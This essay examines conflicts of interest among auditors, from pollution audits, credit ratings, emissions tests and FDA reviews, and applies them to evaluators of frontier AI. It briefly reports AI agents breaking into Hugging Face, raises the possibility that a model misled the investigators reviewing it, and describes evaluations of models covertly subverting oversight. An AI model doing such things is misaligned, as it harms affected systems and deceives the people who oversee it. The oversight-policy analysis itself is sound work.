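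Across all the pollutants, about 29% of audit readings in the control group falsely showed that a plant was within the limit. The new arrangement cut this share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some cheating remained, as auditors in the treatment group still reported 39% of particulate readings just below the limit, while the backchecks found only 14% there.

Some firms worked in both groups at once (15 of the 34 active in the second year), and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal when it worked under the new rules. The difference is therefore unlikely to be explained by more honest firms volunteering for the treatment group. The result also counts against the view that auditors cannot help favouring their clients, since many of these firms evidently could measure pollution accurately and did so when the incentives changed.

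### What the plants did next

About six months after the last audits, Duflo and colleagues measured pollution at the plants again. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the treatment group than in the control group (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

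The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could have been due to chance. The plants that cleaned up were mainly the worst polluters. The board's penalties suggest that honest audits changed a plant's behaviour when the regulator was likely to punish what they revealed. When the board's inspectors found a plant at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the electricity more than 70% of the time. It did so less than 10% of the time for plants at up to one and a half times the limit.

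The pollution result is less secure than the result on false reports because it depends partly on a few control plants with extremely high readings. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the estimated reduction fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. They thought the high readings were genuine because those plants had long records of violations.

The experiment tested all four changes together, so it cannot show the effect of each one, though there are some clues. The pollution levels that auditors reported in the treatment group jumped at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began. The bonus was not randomized, but nothing similar happened in the control group. There is also tentative evidence that auditors in the control group became more accurate after backcheckers had visited one of their plants.

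Higher pay alone is unlikely to explain the result. The researchers estimate that the treatment raised an auditor's average fee by 21,000 rupees, but that doing the tests properly added about 26,000 rupees to its costs. An auditor that expected no checks would have made more money by taking the higher fee and continuing to invent readings.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the package depend on one another. If plants could still choose their auditors, an auditor would want a reputation for leniency despite the backchecks. Without backchecks, plants could bribe whichever auditor the researchers sent. Without a fixed fee, randomly assigned auditors might not be paid enough to cover the cost of the tests. They cautiously estimate that the package costs about $1,300 per plant and brings about $7,300 in benefits from cleaner air and water. The experiment lasted only two years, though,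 and they warn that backcheckers might eventually collude with auditors.

### Ratings before and after issuers began to pay

A credit rating agency grades the risk that a borrower will fail to repay a bond. Until the 1970s, investors paid the two main American agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P), for their ratings. Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds in 1970, and S&P did the same in July 1974. These companies want a high rating because it lets them borrow more cheaply.

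During those four years, the two agencies rated the same bonds, but different parties paid them. In *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) used this difference to test whether the source of payment affects ratings. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose until they no longer differed from Moody's. A general improvement in the bond market would not explain this, because it should have raised Moody's ratings of the same bonds too.

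S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that posed a greater conflict of interest, either because the issuer was likely to pay a higher fee or because it had weaker credit and so more to gain from a better rating. In a summary of the research, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011) put the average rise at about a fifth of a rating category. That rise reduced the interest rate on a bond by roughly 0.1 percentage points and saved the issuer about $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars.

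The comparison is better than the Gujarat experiment at isolating a change in who pays, because the same agency kept rating the same kinds of bond. But it shows how S&P's ratings changed relative to Moody's, and cannot by itself show which agency's ratings were more accurate. S&P might have been too harsh when investors paid it. The pattern across bonds makes that less likely, because S&P would have had to be too harsh mainly on the bonds of issuers that later paid the most or had the most to gain.

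Default rates are a better guide to accuracy. *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?* (Mählmann, 2011) found that companies with a longer relationship with a rating agency had better ratings than otherwise similar companies, yet were no less likely to default. The ratings advantage was larger for companies with more reason to press the agency or manipulate the information they gave it. An agency might become more lenient with an old client, or the client might learn how to present itself. Either would be a reason to limit how long an auditor can keep the same client, although Gujarat's three-year limit did little good by itself.

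### Mortgage securities before 2008

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled mortgages and other debts into securities, including collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), and paid rating agencies to grade them. Many highly rated securities then failed. Those failures don't prove that a conflict of interest was to blame, because the agencies' models might have been wrong no matter how the agencies were paid.

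John Griffin and Dragon Tang separated these explanations by comparing the CDO judgements of two teams within one agency, according to Duflo and colleagues. One team rated new securities and was closer to the business, while the other monitored them afterwards. The monitoring team was more accurate, and the size of the difference between the teams' judgements predicted which securities the agency would later downgrade. Since both teams worked for the same agency, their disagreement is hard to blame on a general failure to foresee the crisis. But the teams did different jobs, so commercial pressure may not explain all of it.

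The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) concludes that ratings paid for by issuers give investors a stronger and less biased signal than ratings paid for by investors or sponsored by governments. It adds that even among mortgage securities and CDOs, higher-rated products defaulted less often over ten years than lower-rated ones.

That shows the ratings contained real information, but an agency could inflate every grade and still rank the securities correctly. The ranking may be all an investor needs to choose between two bonds. A regulator, however, has to decide whether a product meets a fixed safety threshold before it can be sold, and inflating every grade would allow unsafe products to pass.

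Changing who pays can introduce a different bias. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that the Egan-Jones Rating Company, an American agency that investors pay, tended to upgrade bonds that offered a higher yield. Financial rules let some investors hold less capital against highly rated bonds, so those investors may also want inflated ratings. If customers or insurers paid for AI audits, regulators would need to know whether the payer wanted an accurate result or just a pass.

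### When drivers can choose their tester

Many American states license private garages to test whether cars pollute too much. The car's owner wants a pass, and most of the harm from a false pass falls on other people.

Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed about 28 million vehicle tests at 11,423 stations in New York State from 2007 to 2010. The state fixed the fee, so stations could not compete on price. An owner whose car failed was 11% less likely to come back the next year. The fee was only about $11 or $27, depending on the area, but a regular customer might spend thousands of dollars a year on service and repairs.

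Each additional rival within 0.2 miles raised a station's pass rate by less than 0.1 percentage points. Since 93% of cars passed anyway, this meant that about one in every 100 cars that should have failed got through because of the extra rival. The effect is small, but several comparisons suggest that it came from competition for customers:

- Stations that tested only their own organization's vehicles, and so had no customers to lose, did not become more lenient when there were more stations nearby.
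- New stations, which were desperate for customers, responded about four times as strongly as established ones.
- Extra rivals raised pass rates for cars made before 2001, which were easier to pass fraudulently, but had almost no effect on newer cars, which faced a stricter test.

The result for newer cars suggests that regulators can reduce leniency by giving the tester less discretion.

New York's figures don't show the total amount of cheating, but estimates from California, Mexico and New York suggest that stations fraudulently passed between 20% and 50% of cars that should have failed. Pierce and Snyder, in *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, found that when a state tightened its emissions limits, more than half of the vehicles newly at risk of failing passed immediately. New York carried out nearly 7,000 checks on its stations in 2010 and revoked 66 licences, fewer than one for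 every 100 stations. A station deciding whether to pass a good customer's car may have considered the risk of losing its licence small.

### Why the first rival matters most

Most drivers in New York State already had several stations to choose from, which may explain why one more made little difference. Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026), in *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets*, studied Chile, where the government decides how many firms can test cars in each area. About half of the local markets had only one firm. They used more than 15 million inspections of cars at least ten years old to see what happened when the government let in a competitor.

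After a new competitor entered, the existing firm's pass rate for combined emissions and safety inspections rose by nearly 10 percentage points. Its pass rate for emissions alone rose by about 5 points from about 90%, so it failed half as many cars on emissions as before. Pass rates rose most when a monopoly ended, and further rivals had smaller effects. The rise began at least six months before the new firm opened, apparently because the existing firm wanted drivers to know it was lenient before they had another choice.

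The car owner paid for the test before and after the change, so payment alone cannot explain the rise. Firms became lenient when customers could switch to a competitor. Barahona and colleagues also applied the method used in New York to Santiago, where many firms competed, and found almost no effect. Studies that compare markets with many competitors can therefore miss the damage competition has already done.

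Monitoring stations recorded about 20% more fine-particle pollution in areas with a new competitor. An earlier Californian study found no measurable effect on air quality from repairing cars that had failed their first inspection, so the benefits of strict testing may vary by place. In Chile, there was no detectable effect on traffic accidents, perhaps because drivers learned about mechanical faults even when their cars passed.

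Competition made inspections 26% quicker. The inspectors may have been giving better service, or they may have been less thorough. The researchers found no improvement in the other aspects of service they could measure, such as cleanliness.

They recommend giving each area to a single firm chosen by public tender. Firms would compete for the contract but not for individual customers. If an area needs several firms, the government could assign each driver to one and charge a tax for switching. This comes close to Gujarat's random assignment without sending drivers to a distant station. It would also suit a regulator with only two or three qualified auditors, if the regulator could replace a poor one when the contract ended.

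### Where a good name helps

Bennett and colleagues cite research by Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn, who found that competition from a new third agency also raised bond ratings. Companies that pay for ratings may value a generous agency more than an accurate one. Concern for its reputation can therefore make an auditor lenient if its customer is the company it audits.

Commercial interest can also restrain an auditor, if those who rely on the audit can recognize good work and act on it. Even in Gujarat's ordinary market, some audit firms were fairly accurate. *What Does Reputation Buy?* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) suggests that these firms survived because hiring them protected certain plants from the regulator's attention. The better firms seemed to earn more from both audits and consulting, although the estimates are imprecise. Plants that used them also received fewer costly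 penalties.

These plants may have polluted less, which would explain the penalties even if the auditor's reputation had no effect. It is also unclear whether the public benefits when a plant can buy protection by hiring a respected firm. If officials inspect that plant less often, they are less likely to catch a false audit, and the auditor may be tempted to use its good name to hide a violation.

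Mählmann found that investors demanded a discount on bonds from companies with a long relationship with their rating agency, which suggests that they trusted those ratings less. An investor can pay less for a bond whose rating looks too generous. A law that accepts any certificate from a licensed auditor allows no such adjustment, so a certificate from the most lenient auditor is worth as much as one from the strictest.

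Duflo and colleagues think auditors may have more reason to protect their reputation in markets with only a few large firms. But they say recent American history shows that concentration does not keep reports reliable if nobody supervises the auditors.

### Separating payment, choice and competition

The inequality at the start of this section helps explain why these studies seem to identify different causes of distorted findings. When the auditee pays, the auditor has something to lose (F), and choice and competition determine the risk of losing it (q). If either F or q is close to zero, so is the auditor's expected loss from honestly failing the auditee.

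| Study | What changed | What stayed the same | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P's bond ratings | Issuers began to pay | The agency and the comparison with Moody's | Payment by the auditee, and the bargaining power it brings |
| New York car tests | Number of nearby rivals | Who paid, the price and the freedom to choose | More competition in markets that mostly had some |
| Chilean car tests | A rival entered | Who paid | Competition, and in former monopolies the arrival of choice |
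| Gujarat pollution audits | Payer, choice, fee, backchecks and later a bonus | The legal limits and many of the auditors | The combined effect of the reforms |

None of these studies isolated the effect of letting the auditee choose its auditor. The Chilean monopolies come closest to such a test, because drivers had to pay but had little choice of firm. This suggests that a regulator could let a developer pay for its audit if the developer had no say in choosing the auditor.

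The results also show why licensing alone may not be enough. Gujarat's board could strike off dishonest auditors, and New York revoked some stations' licences every year, but cheating was common in both places. Chile already enforced its rules intensively, and Barahona and colleagues doubt that the government could credibly threaten a firm with anything worse than losing its concession. Officials also find it harder to identify offenders by comparing pass rates when all the firms in a market are lenient.

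## How independent are today's AI evaluators, and what would protect them?

Even evaluators that charge nothing need developers to give them access to the next model. According to CalMatters, Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October 2026 that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies will want to keep working with them. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the state assemblymember behind California's new auditor laws, recalls evaluators telling her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." Both statements describe a reason other than profit to soften findings, though neither proves that anyone did so.

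Shares and job prospects can also compromise an evaluator's independence from a developer. Evaluators recruit from AI companies because few other people have the skills. Tech Policy Press points out that these recruits often cannot sell their old employer's shares for some time. An evaluator may also hope to work for a company it is assessing.

### The review of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two METR staff members and a researcher from another non-profit investigated. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI at first gave them only two days on site, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days.

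The investigators had to make sense of about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages. Three people working for six days would each have had to read almost 3,900 messages a day, so the investigators gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. This used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI supplied free, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). A version of the same model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that the model had deliberately misled them.

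Unlike a fee, credits cannot be used to pay an evaluator's salaries. But the credits determined how much evidence the investigators could cover, and OpenAI also controlled how long they could stay. An evaluator that wanted to investigate further would have had to ask the company under investigation for more credits and more time.

There is no sign that OpenAI used this control to get a milder report. The investigators were frank about their methods. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, called the work a "slop-vestigation" and wrote that the output of the AI agents doing the analysis was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. The main weakness was coverage. A team that depends on the company's model and timetable may miss things even if nobody pressures it.

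Evaluators could avoid part of the problem by using another developer's model to read the evidence. But OpenAI might object to sending its secrets to a competitor, so the evaluators would probably need an open model running on computers that neither company controlled.

### From employee-like access to approved lists

On 12 September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match Anthropic's pledge to take in embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside an AI company with continuing access to its models and staff. He said they would have "employee-like access". Ten days later, OpenAI published seven principles for outside assessments. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, notes that the principles include giving the company time to fix the problems assessors find before the findings are published.

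Embedding evaluators inside companies matters because a test just before release may come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such a test could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks also depend on how a company monitors its own use of a model, which an outsider cannot learn by testing the finished model.

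OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations on 16 November. It linked them to its commitments under the White House accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The terms differ a good deal:

| Evaluator | Subject | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI can withhold material on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty |
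| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward), and later its monitoring | One training run; narrower than the assessment METR proposed in October |
| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own tests of whether models behave as intended | Only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings |

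Mother Jones reports that in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the outside team. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four organizations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they can have a substantive conversation, which would discourage employees from reporting problems in confidence.

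OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models. METR can set its own priorities within the training run, which gives it more freedom than an evaluator with a fixed set of tests.

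In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, welcomes the agreements because OpenAI made them voluntarily and the partners are credible, but he concludes that the agreements fall short of Altman's promise. That conclusion seems right, because an employee who could speak only to approved colleagues would have trouble finding out what was going wrong in another team.

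The Goodfire agreement raises a different concern, about commercial ties between evaluator and developer. Mowshowitz relays a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. He thinks Goodfire's assessment looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI. Helping a developer debug its models may make them safer, but a regulator should not treat a company that does this work as an independent judge of the same models.

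Apollo has also worked with OpenAI on earlier projects, which tested training methods that OpenAI designed to stop models from scheming, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo will now assess whether OpenAI's training encouraged models to subvert oversight. California's AB 1405 would forbid auditors to evaluate their own earlier work, according to Mondaq. It would also bar people from auditing anything they had been responsible for at the auditee within the previous 12 months. Whether Apollo would break the first rule depends on how far it shaped the training it will assess. The law would not cover this pilot, however, because it applies to audits of compliance with state law.

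### A right to publish

Apollo negotiated more control over its reports than a confidentiality agreement usually allows. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but it may not request a cut simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how any cuts affect its conclusions and which questions it could not assess.

The rules are tighter for anything Apollo learns by talking to employees. Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. If the logs Apollo can see don't cover that week, it has to ask OpenAI for confirmation. OpenAI can refuse, in which case Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Readers would then know that something was missing but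 might never learn about the monitoring failure.

More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators asked for stronger protection in a September 2026 letter. They wanted evaluators to keep full editorial control, disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest, and get the same access as a company's own safety staff. They also wanted each company to let in several groups of evaluators.

A right to publish helps even an evaluator with few clients, because it applies to each report separately. It also lets other experts check the work. But a developer that cannot change an embarrassing report can still refuse to work with the evaluator again. Evaluators therefore also need access that the developer cannot withdraw, and a regulator needs its own copy of any finding too dangerous or commercially sensitive to publish.

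### California's November recommendations

Both conditions appear in *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a report that California's Government Operations Agency prepared with a panel of four experts, including Gillian Hadfield. It proposes that the state set baseline standards for AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Licensed verification organizations would turn the standards into tests. They would have sufficient access to the models and would give state regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

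The new recommendations are much closer to the regulatory market that Hadfield and Clark proposed than the law Newsom signed in September is. They would make assessment compulsory and add the state safety standards that SB 813 lacks, but they won't be binding unless the legislature passes them.

The report also suggests that the state consider assigning evaluators to companies instead of letting companies hire them. Assigned evaluators need not fear losing a client, even if the market has only one developer, which makes assignment the most promising remedy for frontier AI. The Gujarat experiment supports assignment, although assignment there was random and came with three other reforms.

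Random assignment would be harder than it was in Gujarat because there are so few qualified evaluators. An evaluator that is good at analysing a model's internal workings may know little about biological weapons, so officials would often have to choose evaluators by expertise. An official who wanted to help a local company could use that choice to assign it a lenient evaluator. Publishing the reasons for each assignment would make such favouritism harder to hide.

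Assigning evaluators would also achieve little if the developer could still approve the team's members, choose which employees the team met and decide how long it stayed. OpenAI's contracts give it several of these powers. A state that assigns evaluators needs to remove such powers, or at least let the evaluator appeal to an official when the company refuses a request.

Under the recommendations, AI companies would still pay their auditors, but a surcharge on those fees would go to CalCompute, a planned public cloud computing service. If evaluators could use it, they would have less need for free credits from the companies they investigate.

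Matt O'Shaughnessy of CDT told Jefferson Public Radio that organizations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy a law, and that assessors can then find it harder to win support for deeper changes. Bauer-Kahan thinks strong legal requirements can prevent companies from testing just for show. They may both be right, since even a law that stops a company from refusing an evaluator cannot make its engineers volunteer what they know.

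### A common fund and a federal clearinghouse

Two recent plans would put an intermediary between developers and evaluators. Tech Policy Press proposes a fund to which each leading company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. For a company that spends between $19 billion and $100 billion, this comes to roughly $10 million to $50 million a year. An independent non-profit would run the fund, choose the evaluators and pay them. Evaluators could report interference through a protected channel, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

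The other plan, Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh's *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), calls for a federal body to accredit auditors, collect fees from the industry and assign each audit. Garcia and Siegel Singh would not leave the work to agency staff, because they think recent Supreme Court decisions have exposed federal agencies to more partisan influence. But the clearinghouse would operate under direct government oversight, so the same influence could affect which auditors it accredited and which audits it assigned them.

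Either plan would help an evaluator meet the usual limits on dependence. If no client may supply more than 15% of its income, an evaluator that developers pay directly needs at least seven clients, even if they all pay the same amount. The frontier AI industry probably can't provide that many. An evaluator paid from a fund would have no developer as a paying client.

The fund could still depend on a few companies, however, and the clearinghouse's fees would be voluntary. If six companies contributed equally and one left because it disliked an audit, the fund would lose a sixth of its income. Its managers would know this when they chose the next evaluator. A compulsory levy would remove the threat of withdrawal and also cover developers that preferred to avoid scrutiny. Anthropic has endorsed pooled payment, but a voluntary scheme may miss the companies that most need checking.

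A fund would also have to buy computing time. Otherwise an evaluator could receive its salary from the fund and still have to ask the developer for $400,000 in credits.

### Consulting and rotation after Enron

The collapse of the energy company Enron in 2001 prompted the United States to change how auditors of listed companies work. In 2000, Enron had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for its audit and about $27 million for other services. If Andersen had warned about the accounts, it would have risked losing both kinds of fees.

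Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, listed companies still pay for their own audits, but independent directors are in charge of hiring the auditor. The act bans auditors from selling their audit clients many other services, such as bookkeeping and the design of financial systems. The partners who lead an audit must hand it over to others after five years, and members of the audit team must wait a year before taking a top financial job at the client.

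A ban on consulting removes a large reward for leniency, however many clients the evaluator has. The ban is harder to apply in frontier AI because assessing a system overlaps with helping to improve it. A team that tries to defeat OpenAI's monitoring system also gives the company advice on how to improve it. Evaluators cannot avoid this entirely, but a regulator could forbid them to judge safeguards they designed or to sell other products to a company they assess. Small evaluators might lose income they need under these rules. The regulator would also have fewer evaluators to choose from. If only four organizations were qualified to assess a developer and two already advised it, the regulator could use only the other two.

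Mandatory rotation limits how much an evaluator can lose in future fees by upsetting a client. Suppose the client pays $2 million a year. An evaluator that expects to keep the client for another ten years stands to lose $20 million. If the law ends the relationship after three years, the evaluator has $4 million of later fees to lose during the first year, $2 million during the second and none during the third.

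That reasoning fails if developers choose the replacement, as plants did in Gujarat. An evaluator in its third year at one company would be looking for its next client among perhaps three others, all of which might have heard that it was strict. Rotation therefore works best if a public body assigns the evaluators. Even then, knowledge is lost with each change, because the new team has to learn how the company trains and monitors its models.

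In 2022 the computer scientist Inioluwa Deborah Raji and her co-authors compared audit systems in finance, the environment and health. They concluded that audits alone were unlikely to hold the makers of algorithms to account and that much would depend on the institutions around the audits. The reforms to financial auditing after Enron support this view, because they relied on a new body to check the auditors.

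### Checking the evaluators' work

Proposals for an "auditor of auditors" in AI use the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board as their model. The board's income comes mainly from a levy on listed companies, and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it. It inspects audit firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and most others at least once every three years. Inspectors select some of a firm's audits and check whether the evidence in the files supports the auditor's opinion.

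Inspectors often find that auditors have not gathered enough evidence. This was true of about 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023 and about 39% in 2024. The share of companies that published false accounts could be much lower, since an auditor can reach the right answer with too little evidence, and the inspectors deliberately pick many riskier audits. But the figures do show that licensed professionals with reputations to protect still do a lot of inadequate work more than 20 years after Enron.

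Inspections work only if auditors cannot predict which audits will be inspected. Between 2015 and 2017, senior staff at KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, obtained confidential lists of the audits that the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board planned to inspect. Some of the information came from former board employees whom KPMG had hired. The firm used it to improve its files before the inspectors arrived, and in 2019 it agreed to pay a $50 million penalty. An AI regulator would face a greater risk of such leaks because the inspectors, evaluators and developers would all come from the same small group of experts.

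In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the board and move its work to the Securities and Exchange Commission, but the provision did not make it into the final law. A body that protects auditors from their clients therefore needs more than a secure levy, because legislators can still abolish it.

Backchecks may suit AI particularly well. In Gujarat, a factory's pollution could change between the auditor's visit and the backcheck. An AI developer, however, can save a copy of a model at one stage of training, called a checkpoint, and a second team can run the same test on it months later. The results may vary slightly between runs, but the team can measure that variation. Interviews and observations of staff are much harder to repeat.

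The cost need not be prohibitive. Repeating a fifth of the analysis in the Hugging Face review, the same share as in Gujarat, would cost about $80,000 in computing at the same price, plus staff time. The second team would need the same access as the first. It should not use the same AI model to read the evidence, because that model could repeat its mistakes.

Backchecks remain useful when an evaluator has only a few clients, because a regulator can order one on a single audit. They require at least two competent teams willing to criticize each other. In a field with so few organizations, each team may expect the other to check its work next year, which could make both less critical. Agency staff could avoid this problem by doing some of the backchecks.

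### Withdrawing a licence

California's report proposes letting the state revoke the licences of auditors that lack independence or technical expertise. A small market weakens this remedy more than the others, because an evaluator has little income to lose and officials have few replacements. The threat is weaker still for a non-profit with secure donations.

Regulators can reduce this problem by using smaller penalties. The accounting oversight board can fine a firm, limit its work or bar an individual auditor from the profession without closing the firm. An AI regulator could suspend the leader of a bad evaluation and let the rest of a six-person team keep working under someone else. It could also stop an organization from assessing biological risks but let it continue to test computer security. These penalties require reliable evidence that the evaluation was bad, and officials are unlikely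 to have it unless someone has checked the work.

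## Are agency assessors free of conflicts?

Most remedies for auditors' conflicts of interest rely on officials to assign the auditors, repeat some of their tests and revoke their licences. Officials do not lose a client when they report bad news, but industry fees, the hope of a job with a regulated company, political orders and fear of blame can all affect their judgement. These pressures can push them towards strictness as well as leniency.

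### Fees and deadlines

In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies for reviewing their products, and it later added fees for devices, generic drugs and tobacco. Figures in the Congressional Research Service's *The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Budget* (2026) show how much of the agency's work the industry now pays for:

| FDA program | Industry's share, fiscal 2021 | Industry's share, fiscal 2026 | Fees in fiscal 2026 |
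|---|---|---|---|
| Human drugs | 65% | 73% | $1,813 million |
| Biologics, such as vaccines | 42% | 57% | $342 million |
| Medical devices | 35% | 50% | $459 million |
| Tobacco | 100% | 100% | $688 million |
| Human foods | 1% | 1% | $13 million |
| Whole agency | 46% | 52% | $3,641 million |

The AI Now Institute's 65% figure for 2022 fits the industry's share of the drug program's funding (66% that year), not of the whole agency's (46%). The administration's fiscal 2027 request would raise that share to 75% for drugs and 54% overall.

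A fee probably compromises an agency more when the payer can bargain over it. Tobacco companies pay for all of the FDA's tobacco program, but the law that imposes their fee never needs renewing. Drug and device makers negotiate their fees. The four main medical fee programs all expire by the end of fiscal 2027, according to the National Law Review, so the agency has to negotiate much of its future income with the companies it oversees.

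The fees also influence what the agency does. The FDA can spend them only if taxpayer funding stays above certain levels. According to Citeline's *US FDA Could Miss User Fee Spending Triggers*, employees feared that the agency could meet these conditions under the House of Representatives' fiscal 2026 plan only by cutting work other than reviews.

In return for the fees, the industry got deadlines for FDA reviews. Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn (2008) found in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* that after the deadlines came in, the FDA approved many more drugs in the weeks just before them. The odds that a drug would later leave the market for safety reasons were about 5.5 times as high if the FDA had approved it in the last two months before its deadline. Few drugs were withdrawn, however, so the true figure could have been anywhere from 1.3 to almost 28. Serious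 new warnings were also more common among drugs approved in those two months.

Difficult applications take longer, which might explain part of the difference, but the comparison group included drugs approved after the deadline, which probably included the hardest cases. FDA staff challenged the data and the researchers corrected some errors, so the exact figures deserve little weight. In a later study (2012), Carpenter and other colleagues again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline.

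These results suggest that the FDA rushed some reviews. They do not show that companies bought approvals, since the FDA can meet a deadline by refusing a drug. An AI agency funded entirely by taxpayers would face the same time pressure if the law gave it 30 days to test each model.

### Later jobs in industry

Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad (2016) traced 55 FDA doctors who had reviewed drugs for cancer and blood diseases. Of the 26 who left the agency, 15 went on to work or consult for the drug industry. Two years later, the journal *Science* looked at 16 medical reviewers who had worked on 28 approvals and then left. Eleven were working for or advising companies they had recently regulated.

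Neither study tested whether the prospect of a job changed a decision. An official might go easy on a possible employer, or might be strict to show expertise that the industry would pay for. Studies of other agencies support both possibilities. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann (2018) found that US patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them, and that these patents seemed lower in quality. Ed deHaan and colleagues (2015) found that lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission who later joined private law firms generally pursued tougher cases than colleagues who stayed.

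Government testers of frontier models are more like patent examiners, who can be generous to a firm they hope to join, than government lawyers, who can impress many law firms by winning. Only a few companies would hire someone with a tester's skills, and the tester may have assessed most of them.

Staff at private firms, like agency staff, may be tempted to favor a company that could hire them. Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia (2016) found that credit analysts gave inflated ratings to companies that were about to hire them. A private audit firm may also want to keep the client's business, which is a conflict an agency doesn't have.

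### Political orders and blame

In 2011 the FDA's commissioner, Margaret Hamburg, was ready to let girls under 17 buy an emergency contraceptive without a prescription. President Obama's health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, overruled her. A federal judge later called the decision politically motivated and ordered the agency to lift the restriction. In March 2020, after President Trump had promoted the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine for Covid-19, the FDA authorized its emergency use. The agency withdrew the authorization less than three months later because the drug was unlikely to work.

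Politicians can push an agency towards refusal or approval. Unlike a company that wants a pass, they may want different results from one election to the next.

Fear of blame usually makes officials cautious. If the FDA approves a harmful drug, the public can identify the victims and ask who signed the approval. People who die waiting for a good drug seldom know that it would have saved them. In the 1970s, FDA commissioner Alexander Schmidt complained that Congress had never investigated the agency for failing to approve a drug.

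Whether the FDA is too strict depends on the disease. Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat (2019) compared the harm from approving useless drugs with the harm from rejecting good ones. They concluded that the agency's usual standard of proof was too strict for deadly diseases without good treatments and too lenient for some milder ones. Patients can also press officials to move faster. In the late 1980s, protests by AIDS activists helped persuade the FDA to speed up access to experimental drugs.

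Blame may work differently for an AI agency. Until a serious accident happens, its officials may have more reason to fear being blamed for delaying a release than for wrongly approving one. A developer whose release is delayed knows what it has lost and can complain to the White House, perhaps by warning that China will get ahead, but the people who would be hurt in a catastrophe don't yet know who they are.

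### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let manufacturers' engineers approve parts of a design on its behalf. The FAA used to appoint these engineers, and they reported to the agency. Under a system Boeing adopted in 2009, the company selected them and they reported to its managers. When Boeing developed the 737 MAX, about 1,500 of its employees worked in this system, and an FAA office of a little over 40 people oversaw them.

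The Boeing 737 MAX had a program called MCAS that could push the plane's nose down when a sensor indicated it was too high. During development, Boeing changed MCAS so that it could move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees instead of 0.6 and act at lower speeds. The FAA officials who decided what pilots needed to know made their decision without knowing about the change. MCAS relied on one sensor, and a false reading set it off before each of two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people in total.

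In 2020, the US House transportation committee reported that Boeing had withheld information and that some Boeing employees acting for the FAA had known about a safety concern without telling the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure. The committee also found that FAA managers had sided with Boeing against the agency's own specialists over the MAX's rudder cables and the 787's lightning protection.

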